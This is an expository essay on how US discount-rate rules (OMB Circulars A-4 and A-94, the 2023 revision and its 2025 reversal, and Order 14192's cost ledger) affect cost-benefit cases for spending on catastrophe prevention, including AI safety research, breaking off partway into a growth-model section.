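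Shulman and Thornley also give an example in which the rate does change the verdict at ten years. They imagine a program that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by the same 0.1 points. They say this is too expensive for the United States alone, though worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost. That is right at 7 percent and also at 3 percent, where the benefit to Americans is $945 billion. At 2 percent the benefit is $1.04 trillion, so the United States could justify paying the whole bill itself. (An early online reply to the paper took up the lower rate in OMB's 2023 draft of Circular A-4.)

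The results also depend on the assumption that every cost comes first and every benefit comes last. If the government instead spent $40 billion a year and each year's spending lowered the risk in that same year, discounting would shrink costs and benefits by the same proportion, and the package would return about $3.20 per dollar at any discount rate. A real research program would probably fall in between, since results take time but the government wouldn't have to spend all the money at the start.

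How an agency values lives can matter more than the discount rate it uses. Some health economists value each year of healthy life instead of using the VSL. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley find that the benefit in their standard case is $412 billion at 7 percent, barely more than the full package's $400 billion cost. At $50,000 a year, a figure researchers often cite for medical treatments, the benefit is only $206 billion at 7 percent and $332 billion at 2 percent, so the full package fails at every official rate. Shulman and Thornley reject the $50,000 figure because it dates from the mid-1990s and no one has adjusted it for inflation or income growth. They have a good case, but the full package passes at 7 percent only if agencies reject that figure too.

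### The AI part of the package

AI safety and governance account for about 3 percent of the itemized cost. The money would mainly fund research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside neural networks), and policies for developing AI safely. As federal spending, it would fall under Circular A-94, which uses a 7 percent discount rate in its base case.

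Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how much of the 0.1 points comes from AI. Their inputs can still show how much the AI money would have to achieve to pay for itself. A global catastrophe would kill at least 181.5 million Americans, using their rounding, at a cost of about $1,270 trillion. A $10 billion program paid for today therefore breaks even if:

cut in probability = $10 billion × (1 + r)^10 / $1,270 trillion

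The last column of the table compares this cut with the risk of an AI catastrophe over the decade, which is about 1.05 percent if Ord's 10 percent per century is spread evenly. These figures are also calculated from Shulman and Thornley's inputs.

| Discount rate | Cut in probability needed | Share of AI catastrophes the program must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 1 in 104,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
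| 3 percent | 1 in 95,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 7 percent | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 680 |

At 7 percent, the program is worth its cost if it would prevent one in 680 of the AI catastrophes that would otherwise happen this decade. That seems a low requirement for a $10 billion program. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so the program would increase spending at least tenfold. Some of the most promising work might also have been underfunded at the time.

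The choice of discount rate changes the result only if the program is expected to cut the risk by between 1 in 104,000 and 1 in 65,000. At all three rates, the program passes a cost-benefit test if the expected cut is 1 in 10,000 and fails if it is 1 in a million. Few people could estimate a research program's effect precisely enough to know that it falls in that narrow range.

The required risk reduction grows in proportion to the cost. A regulation that cost AI developers $100 billion would have to lower the risk by 1 in 6,500 at 7 percent, or 1 in 10,400 at 2 percent. If it also delayed useful AI products, the analysis would have to include the value of those products to the public, which could be large. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion covers research and policy work but not the cost of a slowdown.

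Passing this test would not show that $10 billion is the right amount to spend. Parson criticized Posner for comparing total spending with total risk instead of comparing each additional dollar with the risk it removes. The first billion dollars of AI safety research might reduce risk far more than the tenth. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply, partly because safety measures overlap. In their example, either of two measures against engineered pathogens would halve a 1 percent risk on its own, but once one is in place, the other removes only another quarter of a percentage point.

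Shulman and Thornley have a second argument for the biological programs that does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. A program that lowered the yearly chance of another one from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the roughly $30 billion a year that the biological items cost. The AI program is much cheaper and would have to achieve very little to justify its cost, but because no AI catastrophe has ever happened, the case for it relies entirely on judgment.

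### Where the 0.1 points come from

The main objection to the calculation is that Shulman and Thornley assert the size of the risk reduction without measuring it. They acknowledge that fully defending the 0.1-point figure would take more detail than a chapter allows, and that experts disagree about the likely effects of the nuclear measures.

Shulman and Thornley reply with a thought experiment about an enormous number of worlds like ours, which differ only in the things we are uncertain about. If our evidence suggests a 55 percent chance that the next president will be a Democrat, then a Democrat is the next president in 55 percent of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds. They call this "a low bar" and find it plausible that the package would clear it.

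The thought experiment makes the claim easier to picture but adds no evidence for it. A reader who doubts that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 points has the same reason to doubt that it would save 1 world in 1,000. It is more helpful to compare the claim with their estimate of the total risk. If the chance of a global catastrophe this decade is 1.85 percent, it happens in about 18 or 19 of every 1,000 worlds, and the package has to prevent one of them. That seems reasonable for $400 billion of well-chosen spending. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points requires it to prevent about five, more than a quarter of the total, which is much harder to accept without a detailed argument.

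With cautious values for the other inputs and a 7 percent discount rate, the package fails the cost-benefit test if it reduces the risk by less than 0.062 percentage points, so overestimating the reduction by a factor of 1.7 would reverse the result. At 2 percent, the package could withstand an overestimate by a factor of 2.6. Shulman and Thornley's own two estimates of the reduction differ by a factor of 5, so uncertainty about what the package would achieve is a bigger problem for the calculation than the choice of discount rate.

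The economist and politician Andrew Leigh raised the same problem more generally in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026). An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but no such record exists for human extinction, so expected values are hard to calculate. He still argued for keeping cost-benefit analysis as a disciplined way to think about the size of the loss.

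That defense works better for the AI program than for the package as a whole. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe this decade is about 0.1 percent, a tenth of what Ord's figure implies. At a 7 percent discount rate, the $10 billion would then have to prevent 1 in 68 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, instead of 1 in 680. A skeptic could reasonably doubt that it would, but would have to explain why the research was so unlikely to help.

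## November 2023: the 2 percent default rate

OMB replaced both rates in 2023. Its April draft of a new Circular A-4 set the default discount rate at 1.7 percent. The final version, issued on November 9, set it at 2 percent and had no 7 percent rate. The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to nearly all final rules from January 2025, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie report in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). OMB withdrew it early in 2025, so agencies used it for less than a year.

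### How OMB reached 2 percent

OMB kept the method behind the old 3 percent rate, which was to average the real yield on ten-year Treasury debt over 30 years, but updated the period to 1993–2022. That change alone would have given a rate of 1.4 percent, according to OMB's *Preamble* (2023) to the draft. Two changes in how OMB measured inflation raised the rate to 2 percent.

In 2003, OMB had taken the yield on ordinary Treasury notes and subtracted the inflation that later occurred. But buyers accept a yield based on the inflation they expect, and their expectations are often wrong. In 2023, for the years from 2003 on, OMB instead used yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, bonds whose principal rises with consumer prices, so buyers know their real yield in advance. This brought the average real yield to 1.7 percent.

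OMB made the other change after the public comments. The draft used the consumer price index, but OMB decided that the price index for personal consumption expenditures was better because it reflects how people switch between products when prices change. That index usually rises more slowly, by about 0.3 percentage points a year, which makes real yields higher. For example, if a bond yields 4 percent and the consumer price index rises by 2.3 percent, the real yield is 1.7 percent. If the other index rises by only 2 percent, the real yield by that measure is 2 percent. In the appendix to the final circular, OMB (2023) simply adds 0.3 to 1.7 to get 2 percent.

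The rate also depends on the years chosen. Starting in 1968 instead of 1993 would have given between 2.0 and 2.75 percent, depending on the inflation measure, because the longer period includes the high rates of the 1980s. OMB also cites an estimate that relatively safe assets around the world returned about 0.8 percent a year from 1900 to 2016. In the standard case, where Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package produces a $1.27 trillion benefit in year 10, the present value would be $1.17 trillion at 0.8 percent and $968 billion at 2.75 percent. Raising the rate from 1.7 to 2 percent reduces it from $1.07 trillion to $1.04 trillion.

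Nine outside experts reviewed the draft, and several thought 1.7 percent was too low because the Federal Reserve had held interest rates down for much of the period. Cordes makes this objection in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026), and thinks even 2 percent may be below the long-run rate. Kip Viscusi argues in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions* (2025) that 3 percent would be a better guide than 2 percent if the Federal Reserve's policy did not last.

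OMB had a partial answer, because rates had been falling long before the policy began. That earlier decline explains why 3 percent was out of date, but the policy could still have pushed rates lower after 2008. More recent evidence favors OMB, whose estimates of the government's long-term real borrowing costs for 2026 reach 2.0 percent, not 3. OMB also planned to update the default every three years, so the rate would have risen if bond yields had stayed higher.

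### Why OMB dropped the 7 percent rate

According to OIRA's *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (2023), analysts had defended the 7 percent rate as a way to account for risk and for the investment that a rule displaces. OIRA thought other methods handled both better.

The 7 percent rate mixes compensation for risk with time preference. Private investments can fail, so investors want a reward for bearing that risk as well as for waiting. Suppose a safe bond pays 2 percent and a share in a company returns 7 percent on average. Someone who owns both is equally impatient about each, so the extra 5 points are a reward for risk. An agency that discounts at 7 percent therefore reduces the value of a benefit every year for a risk that the benefit may not carry.

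Under the 2023 guidance, an agency would preferably account for risk by replacing an uncertain benefit with the certain amount that people would accept instead, then discounting that amount at 2 percent. If this wasn't feasible, it could add a risk premium to the discount rate, based on how closely the rule's benefits rise and fall with the whole economy. For federal spending, OMB's *Circular A-94 Appendix D* (2023) likewise starts from a risk-free rate of 2.0 percent and treats the risk premium separately.

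A risk premium makes sense for a project like a new airport, which is most valuable when the economy is booming. Preventing a catastrophe is more like insurance, because its benefits come when things would otherwise have gone very badly. That suggests no premium, or even a negative one. AI complicates this, since a catastrophe might be more likely in a world where AI had advanced quickly and made people richer. But it would be hard to justify a premium of five percentage points on that basis.

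### The shadow price of capital

OMB told agencies to account for displaced investment by using the shadow price of capital, the multiplier that converts lost investment into lost consumption. Pizer and Prest (2025), in *Circular A-4*, confirm that this method replaced the 7 percent rate in the final guidance. In the draft, OMB suggested multipliers between 1.0 and 1.2. The lower figure assumes that foreign investors replace all the capital a rule displaces, and the higher one assumes that they replace none.

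The multiplier comes from adding up what a dollar of capital would have produced over its life. In the simplest model in the preamble:

shadow price = gross return on capital / (consumption discount rate + depreciation rate)

The gross return is what capital earns before depreciation. Suppose capital depreciates by 10 percent a year and earns 7 percent after depreciation, so the gross return is 17 percent. At a consumption rate of 2 percent, the shadow price is 17/(10 + 2), or about 1.4. If capital earned only the consumption rate after depreciation, the shadow price would be 1, because displacing investment would cost no more than displacing consumption. Other assumptions can give a higher shadow price. OMB cites published estimates from 1.1 to 2.2 for an economy closed to foreign capital, so 1.2 is not an upper limit.

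The table applies the multiplier to the cost in the standard case, as if all $400 billion came out of private investment. It does not apply the multiplier to the benefit, because preventing deaths does not mainly increase investment.

| Method | Cost after adjustment | Present value of the benefit | Gain | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | $400 billion | $646 billion | $246 billion | 17 years |
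| 2 percent, shadow price 1.0 | $400 billion | $1,042 billion | $642 billion | 58 years |
| 2 percent, shadow price 1.2 | $480 billion | $1,042 billion | $562 billion | 49 years |
| 2 percent, shadow price 2.2 | $880 billion | $1,042 billion | $162 billion | 18 years |

A shadow price of 1.2 reduces the gain by $80 billion, while the 7 percent rate reduces it by about $400 billion. The 7 percent rate has the larger effect because the extra five points of discounting apply every year, while the shadow price multiplies the cost once, however long the benefit takes to arrive. The two methods have the same effect when the benefit is a little under four years away. After 50 years, the 7 percent rate reduces a benefit to an eleventh of its value at 2 percent, while a shadow price of 1.2 still adds only a fifth to the cost. The shadow price has to reach 2.2, the top of the published range, to bring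 the break-even delay close to what it was at 7 percent.

Some critics of the 7 percent rate also disliked its replacement. In its *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, called the old rate a crude rule of thumb but insisted that the opportunity cost of capital is an interest rate and that a multiplier of 1 or 1.2 cannot stand in for it. But a one-time multiplier fits much better, because Americans save only about 20 percent of their income and so would have consumed most of the profits from a lost investment along the way. CEI would be right if investors reinvested all their profits, since the loss would then compound at 7 percent indefinitely.

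Cordes accepts that the shadow price is the correct method in principle, but doubts that agencies would apply it consistently without detailed examples. Tracing who ultimately pays for a rule is hard. For agencies that had not done this, the draft recommended two extreme calculations using a shadow price of 1.2, one with all the costs and none of the benefits falling on investment, and one with the reverse. The third row of the table shows the first calculation, which is the less favorable of the two for a program that prevents deaths.

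### The official declining schedule

The 2023 circular also gave the United States its first official schedule of declining rates. The reason was uncertainty about future interest rates, which makes low rates count for more at long horizons. OMB set the following defaults:

| Year in which the effect occurs | Discount rate |
|---|---|
| 2023 to 2079 | 2.0 percent |
| 2080 to 2094 | 1.9 percent |
| 2095 to 2105 | 1.8 percent |
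| 2106 to 2115 | 1.7 percent |
| 2116 to 2125 | 1.6 percent |
| 2126 to 2134 | 1.5 percent |
| 2135 to 2143 | 1.4 percent |
| 2144 to 2153 | 1.3 percent |
| 2154 to 2163 | 1.2 percent |
| 2164 to 2172 | 1.1 percent |

To produce these figures, OMB simulated 100,000 possible paths for interest rates. Each path combined a randomly drifting trend with shorter-term fluctuations, with rates kept at or above zero. OMB then averaged the discount factors across the paths and calculated the annual rates that give the same averages.

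Each year's rate discounts a value only to the year before. An analyst discounting a benefit from 2150 would apply 1.3 percent for the years back to 2144, then 1.4 percent back to 2135, and so on up to 2 percent. On this schedule, $100 billion in 2150 is worth $10.4 billion in 2023. It would be worth $8.1 billion at a flat 2 percent and about $19 million at a flat 7 percent.

The schedule's declining rates raise the present value of a benefit 127 years away by less than a third, and they don't affect benefits that arrive before 2080. An agency using the 2023 circular would therefore discount deaths from an AI catastrophe in 2035 or 2060 at 2 percent.

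Cordes complained that OMB offered little justification for its particular schedule and that the results are sensitive to the assumptions behind it. The preamble supports his second point, since OMB acknowledges there that its ban on negative rates strongly influences the results. The objection is serious for climate policy or nuclear waste, but it does not apply to deaths before 2080.

### A reply to Shulman and Thornley

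Shulman and Thornley's paper came out about three weeks before the April draft. In a later online reply, a reader urged them to redo their analysis along the draft's lines, with the lower discount rate, more attention to effects abroad, and break-even analysis in place of contested probabilities.

The reader called 1.7 percent drastically different from the 7 percent in the standard case. The lower rate raises the benefit from $646 billion to $1.07 trillion, but the package already passed the cost-benefit test at 7 percent. The other suggestions could have mattered more.

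Shulman and Thornley count only the 181,500 expected deaths avoided in the United States. Worldwide, the same cut in risk would avoid about 5 million. Valuing every death at the same $7 million would multiply the benefit by 27. Agencies might well use lower values for poorer countries, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when estimating climate damage. Counting each foreign death as a tenth of an American one would still multiply the benefit by 3.7, while lowering the discount rate from 7 to 2 percent multiplies it by 1.6.

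The final circular kept the main focus on US citizens and residents, but OIRA listed situations in which effects on foreigners might be relevant, such as when other countries would respond to a US rule with rules of their own. AI safety could be one of these situations if American testing requirements made it easier to persuade other governments to adopt similar ones. Viscusi supported reporting global benefits for problems like climate change, but wanted the benefits to Americans to always be the primary figure.

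The reader also thought the analysis should reflect people's aversion to risk. In 2023 OMB stopped telling agencies to assume that people care only about average outcomes, and it used an elasticity of 1.4 to measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Someone with an income of $60,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $50,000 of it faces an average loss of $500, but with an elasticity of 1.4 would pay about $1,540 to eliminate the risk. The adjustment would increase the value of preventing an economic collapse. It would not change the standard case, which counts only deaths, because the value of a statistical life is already based on what people pay to reduce risks.

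The reader also raised a more basic objection, that estimates of catastrophe risk from forecasters and prediction markets might look too speculative to survive public comment, OIRA review and lawsuits. An agency can instead use break-even analysis, which calculates how large a cut in probability a rule would need to justify its cost. OMB notes in the preamble that agencies had already used such comparisons for rare disasters, although the 2003 circular had no explicit guidance on them. The draft circular recommended the method when an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophe but not how much a rule would change its probability.

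The calculation is the same as for Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI program, except that a rule's cost may also have to be multiplied by the shadow price. If a rule takes $100 billion out of AI developers' investment in chips and data centers, a shadow price of 1.2 raises its cost to $120 billion. On the standard case's figures and at a 2 percent discount rate, the rule has to lower the probability of a catastrophe by at least 1 in 8,700 to justify that cost, compared with 1 in 10,400 without the multiplier.

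The agency then only has to argue that the true effect is larger than 1 in 8,700, which is easier than defending an exact estimate. But if one expert thinks the rule would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000 and another thinks 1 in 100,000, the rule is justified under the first estimate but not the second, and the calculation can't settle which is right. OMB also asked for comments on using subjective probabilities, meaning degrees of belief, where historical records are a poor guide.

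### The dispute over a single rate

The more common complaint about the new discount rate was that the circular set only one rate. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (Blomquist 2024) collects the advice of all nine reviewers, including Blomquist. They were commenting on the draft's rate of 1.7 percent.

| Reviewer | Preferred main rate | Other rates |
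|---|---|---|
| Joseph Aldy | Lower than before, no figure | Several, to convey uncertainty |
| Glenn Blomquist | No figure, concerned about people who face much higher rates | At least one |
| Cary Coglianese | No figure | Several, probably including 3 percent |
| Joseph Cordes | 3 percent | 2 percent, and 4 or 5 percent |
| Scott Farrow | 3 percent | Any that analysts can justify |
| Kenneth Gillingham | 2 percent | None, but use the shadow price |
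| William Pizer | 3 percent, including 1 point for risk | 2 and 4.5 percent |
| Christina Romer | 2 to 3 percent | Yearly figures, so that readers can apply their own rates |
| Kip Viscusi | 2 percent | 3 percent |

Blomquist sees a near consensus on a main rate of about 3 percent, but the quotations he gives don't quite support that. Only three reviewers named 3 percent as the default, and Pizer reached it by adding a risk premium to the same 2 percent that OMB later adopted. The reviewers agreed much more clearly on showing more than one rate. The main exception was Gillingham, who wanted to keep the draft's structure and not return to 3 and 7 percent.

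Others made similar requests. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under President George W. Bush, asked for multiple rates, Viscusi reports, and a group that included her predecessor, John Graham, proposed 3 and 5 percent. The conservative Manhattan Institute's *Comment Letter Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* recommended the same rates, on the grounds that most American households can't borrow as cheaply as the government. Donald Kenkel, a past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, objected more broadly that parts of the draft departed from the field's standard principles.

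OMB raised the rate to 2 percent, a number that had support, but kept a single default. In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed about 200 experts and found that more than three-quarters considered a risk-free rate of 2 percent acceptable. More than a hundred economists told OMB that the reduction was well justified, and Resources for the Future (RFF) endorsed the focus on time preference in its *Public Comments on Updates to Circular A-4 and A-94*. None of this shows that agencies should leave out other rates, since an expert can find 2 percent acceptable and still want to see the result at 3 percent.

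The argument for a single rate is that an agency has to make a single decision. If a rule passes at one rate and fails at another, officials can emphasize whichever result they prefer. This was a weakness of the 3 and 7 percent system, whose two rates measured different things. But the reviewers' alternatives were mostly competing estimates of the same thing, and an analyst can combine such estimates by averaging their discount factors, much as OMB did for its long-term schedule. If 2, 3 and 5 percent are equally likely to be right, the average factor in year 10 is 0.73, equivalent to a constant rate of about 3.25 percent. The benefit in the standard case is then $922 billion. The agency could report that figure as its main result, alongside the result at each rate.

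In the standard case, the benefit exceeds the cost at every proposed rate. Even at 5 percent, the highest of these, the benefit is $780 billion, nearly twice the cost. The choice of rate mattered much more for climate policy. Pizer and Prest note that going from 3 to 2 percent can by itself more than double the estimated damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. The same change adds only 10 percent to the benefit in the standard case.

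Viscusi also told OMB in July 2023 that several discount rates would help its new circular last longer, because administrations with different views could use the results.

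## 2025 and 2026: the return to 3 and 7 percent

On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the 2023 circular with all its appendices and to reinstate the September 2003 text (Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register 2025). OMB withdrew the 2023 circular on February 12, fifteen months after issuing it, so agencies again report their results at 3 and 7 percent. The 2 percent rate had applied to most final rules for only six weeks.

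The order's stated aim is to cut what people and businesses spend on complying with federal rules. It does not discuss discount rates or address OMB's 2023 arguments against 3 and 7 percent, so the case for those rates is still the one OMB made in 1992 and 2003.

Eight weeks later, on April 8, 2025, OMB revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-94, which covers federal spending. Memorandum M-25-23 reinstated the 1992 text and kept only the appendix of Treasury-based rates from the 2023 version. During those eight weeks, a benefit ten years away was counted at 82 percent of its value if it came from a federal program, and at 74 or 51 percent if it came from a regulation.

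OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 through late June 2026, and no new draft seems to have appeared by early December. In the standard case, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package still passes the cost-benefit test at both 3 and 7 percent.

### The restored rates in practice

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has passed the change on by telling its staff to use a discount rate that reflects Order 14192, according to *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data.

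EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (October 2026) illustrates the periods involved in an ordinary rule. It covers proposed changes to emission standards for oil and gas sites. EPA projects that the changes would increase both emissions and economic surplus (the combined gains of producers and consumers). It adds up the surplus from 2027 to 2050 and discounts it to 2025.

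The choice between the restored rates matters more for later benefits than for early ones. A dollar of benefit in 2027 is worth 94 cents in 2025 at 3 percent and 87 cents at 7 percent. A dollar in 2050 is worth 48 cents at 3 percent and 18 cents at 7 percent. A benefit of $100 million every year from 2027 through 2050 is worth $1.64 billion at 3 percent and $1.07 billion at 7 percent. The 3 percent total is about 1.5 times the 7 percent total, compared with 2.6 times for a single benefit in 2050. The choice of rate would likewise matter less for an AI safety rule that lowered the risk a little every year than for one that worked only at the end of the period.

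Discounting affects only the benefits that an agency has expressed in numbers. Robinson (2025) points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some contain no numerical benefits. An agency writing an AI safety rule would be tempted to omit numerical benefits too, because it has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate them. If it described the avoided deaths only in words, its reported benefits would be the same at a 2 percent discount rate as at 7 percent.

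### A regulation compared with a spending program

The two circulars can lead to different conclusions about whether the same $10 billion expenditure is justified. Suppose the money would lower the probability of a global catastrophe by 1 in 80,000, with the benefit arriving in year 10. On the standard case's figures, that avoids about 2,270 expected American deaths, worth $15.9 billion before discounting. The present value is $11.8 billion at 3 percent, which is more than the cost, and $8.1 billion at 7 percent, which is less.

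If a regulation makes AI developers spend the $10 billion, Circular A-4 has the agency report both a gain of $1.8 billion at 3 percent and a loss of $1.9 billion at 7 percent. Officials can then argue about which rate fits better. If Congress instead appropriates the $10 billion for safety research, Circular A-94 makes 7 percent the base case, so the main result is the $1.9 billion loss.

The 1992 text of A-94 has some exceptions, but they would not help this program much.

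- Agencies should show how the result changes at other discount rates. The program's analysts could report the $1.8 billion gain at 3 percent, but only as a supplement to the base case.
- With OMB's agreement, they could use the shadow price of capital instead of the 7 percent rate, which is probably the best route for a program whose benefits are mostly lives.
- Treasury-based rates apply when an investment saves the government itself money. If an agency hardened its own computers against AI-driven attacks, it could discount the savings on future repairs at 1.6 percent for a ten-year project in 2026. Where a project produces both federal savings and public benefits, the agency has to use 7 percent unless it can divide the costs between them.
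- The circular does not cover water projects and a few other categories, none of which includes AI research.

The Treasury-based rates are no use for either version of the $10 billion example, because OMB rules them out for both kinds of analysis.

### The separate ledger of costs

Order 14192 also created a second set of accounts, which counts costs but not benefits. For each new regulation, an agency must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and savings from repeals must offset the new rule's costs. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of each agency's new rules, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From 2026, OMB sets a yearly cost allowance for each agency, which the agency may exceed only if the law requires it or OMB's director approves in writing.

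OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) tells agencies to convert all costs and savings to 2024 dollars and to discount them at 7 percent. They don't repeat the calculation at 3 percent. In OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, the office adds that agencies should treat the effects of a rule as permanent unless they have a specific and credible reason not to. For a cost that recurs every year forever, the present value is simple:

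present value = yearly cost / discount rate

In OIRA's example, a new rule costs $200 million a year indefinitely. Dividing that by 0.07 gives a present value of $2.9 billion. Another agency action delays a reporting requirement by one year and saves $200 million once. The two amounts cancel out in the first year, but the rule keeps costing money after that. OIRA therefore converts the single saving into a permanent yearly amount by multiplying it by 0.07, which gives $14 million a year, the interest $200 million would earn at 7 percent.

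The assumption that a rule is permanent matters when the rule covers a fast-moving technology. If an AI testing rule cost $200 million a year but expired after ten years, the present value of its costs at 7 percent would be $1.4 billion, about half what it would be if the rule were permanent. An agency could argue that a fixed expiry date is a credible reason to depart from the default assumption.

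OIRA defends the single rate by arguing that it does not systematically favor costs or savings. That is right for the ledger, where the costs of one action may come before or after the savings from another. In the analysis of a particular rule, benefits rarely come much before costs, so a high discount rate tends to count against the rule. But the rate can still matter a great deal for a given offset. A one-time cost of $10 billion is harder to offset at the higher rate, because it requires permanent savings of $700 million a year at 7 percent, compared with $300 million a year at 3 percent. The higher rate makes a permanent cost easier to offset. If a rule costs $700 million a year, the one-time saving needed to offset it is $10 billion at 7 percent and $23.3 billion at 3 percent.

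The next table shows how the $10 billion example would appear in each calculation, setting aside the ledger's adjustment to 2024.

| Calculation | Cost | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, Circular A-4 at 3 percent | $10 billion | $11.8 billion | Gain of $1.8 billion |
| Regulation, Circular A-4 at 7 percent | $10 billion | $8.1 billion | Loss of $1.9 billion |
| Spending program, Circular A-94 base case at 7 percent | $10 billion | $8.1 billion | Loss of $1.9 billion |
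| Regulation, Order 14192 ledger at 7 percent | $10 billion | Not counted | Cost of $10 billion |

The ledger entry would be the same if the rule lowered the risk by 1 in 1,000 and its benefits exceeded $600 billion. Repealing an AI safety rule would count as a saving, with no deduction for the deaths the rule would have prevented. The ledger would normally exclude a research program because it is spending, not regulation, but it might include new reporting conditions on the program's grants.

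OMB says that none of this changes how agencies weigh benefits under the 1993 order on regulatory review. That is true, but the ledger adds a requirement that a rule cannot meet by having larger benefits. An agency with a very good AI safety rule and nothing left to repeal would have to ask OMB to transfer another agency's savings to it or grant an exemption.

National security is the most promising exemption. The order exempts rules issued with respect to a national security function, and preventing an AI catastrophe could plausibly qualify. But OMB has defined the exemption narrowly. First, the cost-benefit analysis has to show that the rule's main direct benefit is better national or homeland security. Second, for a binding rule, OIRA and the agency have to agree that there is "good cause" to skip public notice and comment, for example because waiting would be impracticable. An agency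 that planned to spend a year taking comments on its testing standards would struggle to meet the second condition.

Other exemptions mostly delay the need for offsets. In an emergency, or when Congress has set a deadline for the rule, an agency can usually issue the rule first and find the offsets later. An agency that adopted a foreign government's AI standards could still need offsets, because OMB says that agencies may need them when they match international rules that raise costs for Americans.

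For an AI safety rule, the ledger could easily be a bigger obstacle than the discount rate. Going from 2 percent back to 7 percent reduces the benefit by 38 percent in the standard case, but the ledger calculation, which can stop the rule, leaves out the benefit entirely.

### Did OMB need another review?

A legal objection to the 2025 change is that OMB could not replace the 2023 Circular A-4 without a review comparable to the one that version had received. The Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which Congress passed in 2000, requires OMB to report on the costs and benefits of federal rules. It also requires OMB's director to issue guidelines that standardize how agencies measure them, and to provide for independent, external peer review of those guidelines. OMB (2023) cited the Act in its notice of the revised circular, and noted that the draft had gone through public comment, external peer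 review and review by other agencies. OMB replaced that version 12 days after the president's order.

OMB can reasonably reply that the 2003 text went through public comment and peer review before OMB first issued it, and that the Act does not say OMB must repeat the process to bring back an earlier version. This reply is stronger on procedure than on substance, because the 2003 reviewers could not have considered the two decades of falling interest rates that followed. Even if a court accepted the objection, it would probably send OMB back to complete a review, which could end with the same two rates.

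Courts could matter more when someone challenges a particular rule. Graham and Noe describe a series of decisions in which judges struck down rules because agencies had not reasonably weighed costs against benefits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a regulation is not "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Graham and Noe expect this to make good cost-benefit analysis more important to a rule's survival.

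An AI safety rule with net benefits at 3 percent but net costs at 7 percent would be open to such a challenge, because its opponents could quote the agency's own figures. A rule does not have to show net benefits at both rates. The agency could explain why 3 percent suits its rule better, or point to benefits it could not quantify. But it would have to make that argument carefully, whereas under the 2023 circular it would not have had to report a 7 percent result.

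### How long the two rates may last

Graham and Noe expect OIRA to keep requiring several discount rates, though not necessarily 3 and 7 percent. Most of the 2023 peer reviewers wanted more than one rate, so a future administration would have expert support for keeping several. The 7 percent rate has less support, and Graham and Noe cite work arguing that it is too high for benefits spread over many decades, even if it correctly measures the average return on private capital.

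Graham and Noe also cite a 2024 working paper in which Frikk Nesje, Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argue against reporting results at several rates, because multiple results confuse regulators. But reporting only one result would make the decision look simpler, while the choice of rate would matter just as much.

Graham and Noe also point out that the 2003 circular does not forbid agencies to show results at a declining discount rate, as long as they show results at 3 and 7 percent too. The circular's provision for effects on later generations, which allows an extra calculation at a lower positive rate, fits an AI catastrophe well. An agency could therefore add a third result based on the 2023 schedule. Because that schedule stays at 2 percent until 2080, the third result for the standard case would match the benefit the agency would have reported before the reversal. The agency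 would have to provide its own justification for the schedule, since OMB no longer endorses it.

In February 2026, a year after the reversal, Cordes still thought another revision of A-4 was warranted. Robinson says it is unknown whether OMB will try again soon, and stresses that better guidance would achieve little unless agencies also had the data and trained analysts to apply it.

The British government has meanwhile cut its headline discount rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, confirming the change in HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) on October 28. The University of York (2026) reports that the decision followed a review led by Freeman and Groom, two of the economists who argue against reporting several rates. The government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed to reviewing the rate every five years. The cut raises the present value of a benefit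 ten years away by about 5 percent, and that of one 30 years away by about 16 percent.

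## 2025 and 2026: economic growth models of spending on AI risk

Shulman and Thornley asked whether one package of programs was worth its cost. Some economists who study long-run growth have asked more broadly what share of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI. Their models also use discount rates, but apply them to wellbeing, whereas OMB applies its rates to money. The same percentage can therefore mean very different things.

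### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a society that faces a single risk of extinction from AI, ten years from now. Until then it can divide its income between consumption and safety. His baseline inputs are:

- The risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
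- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year.
- Wellbeing next year counts for 0.99 of wellbeing this year, which comes to 0.904 over ten years.

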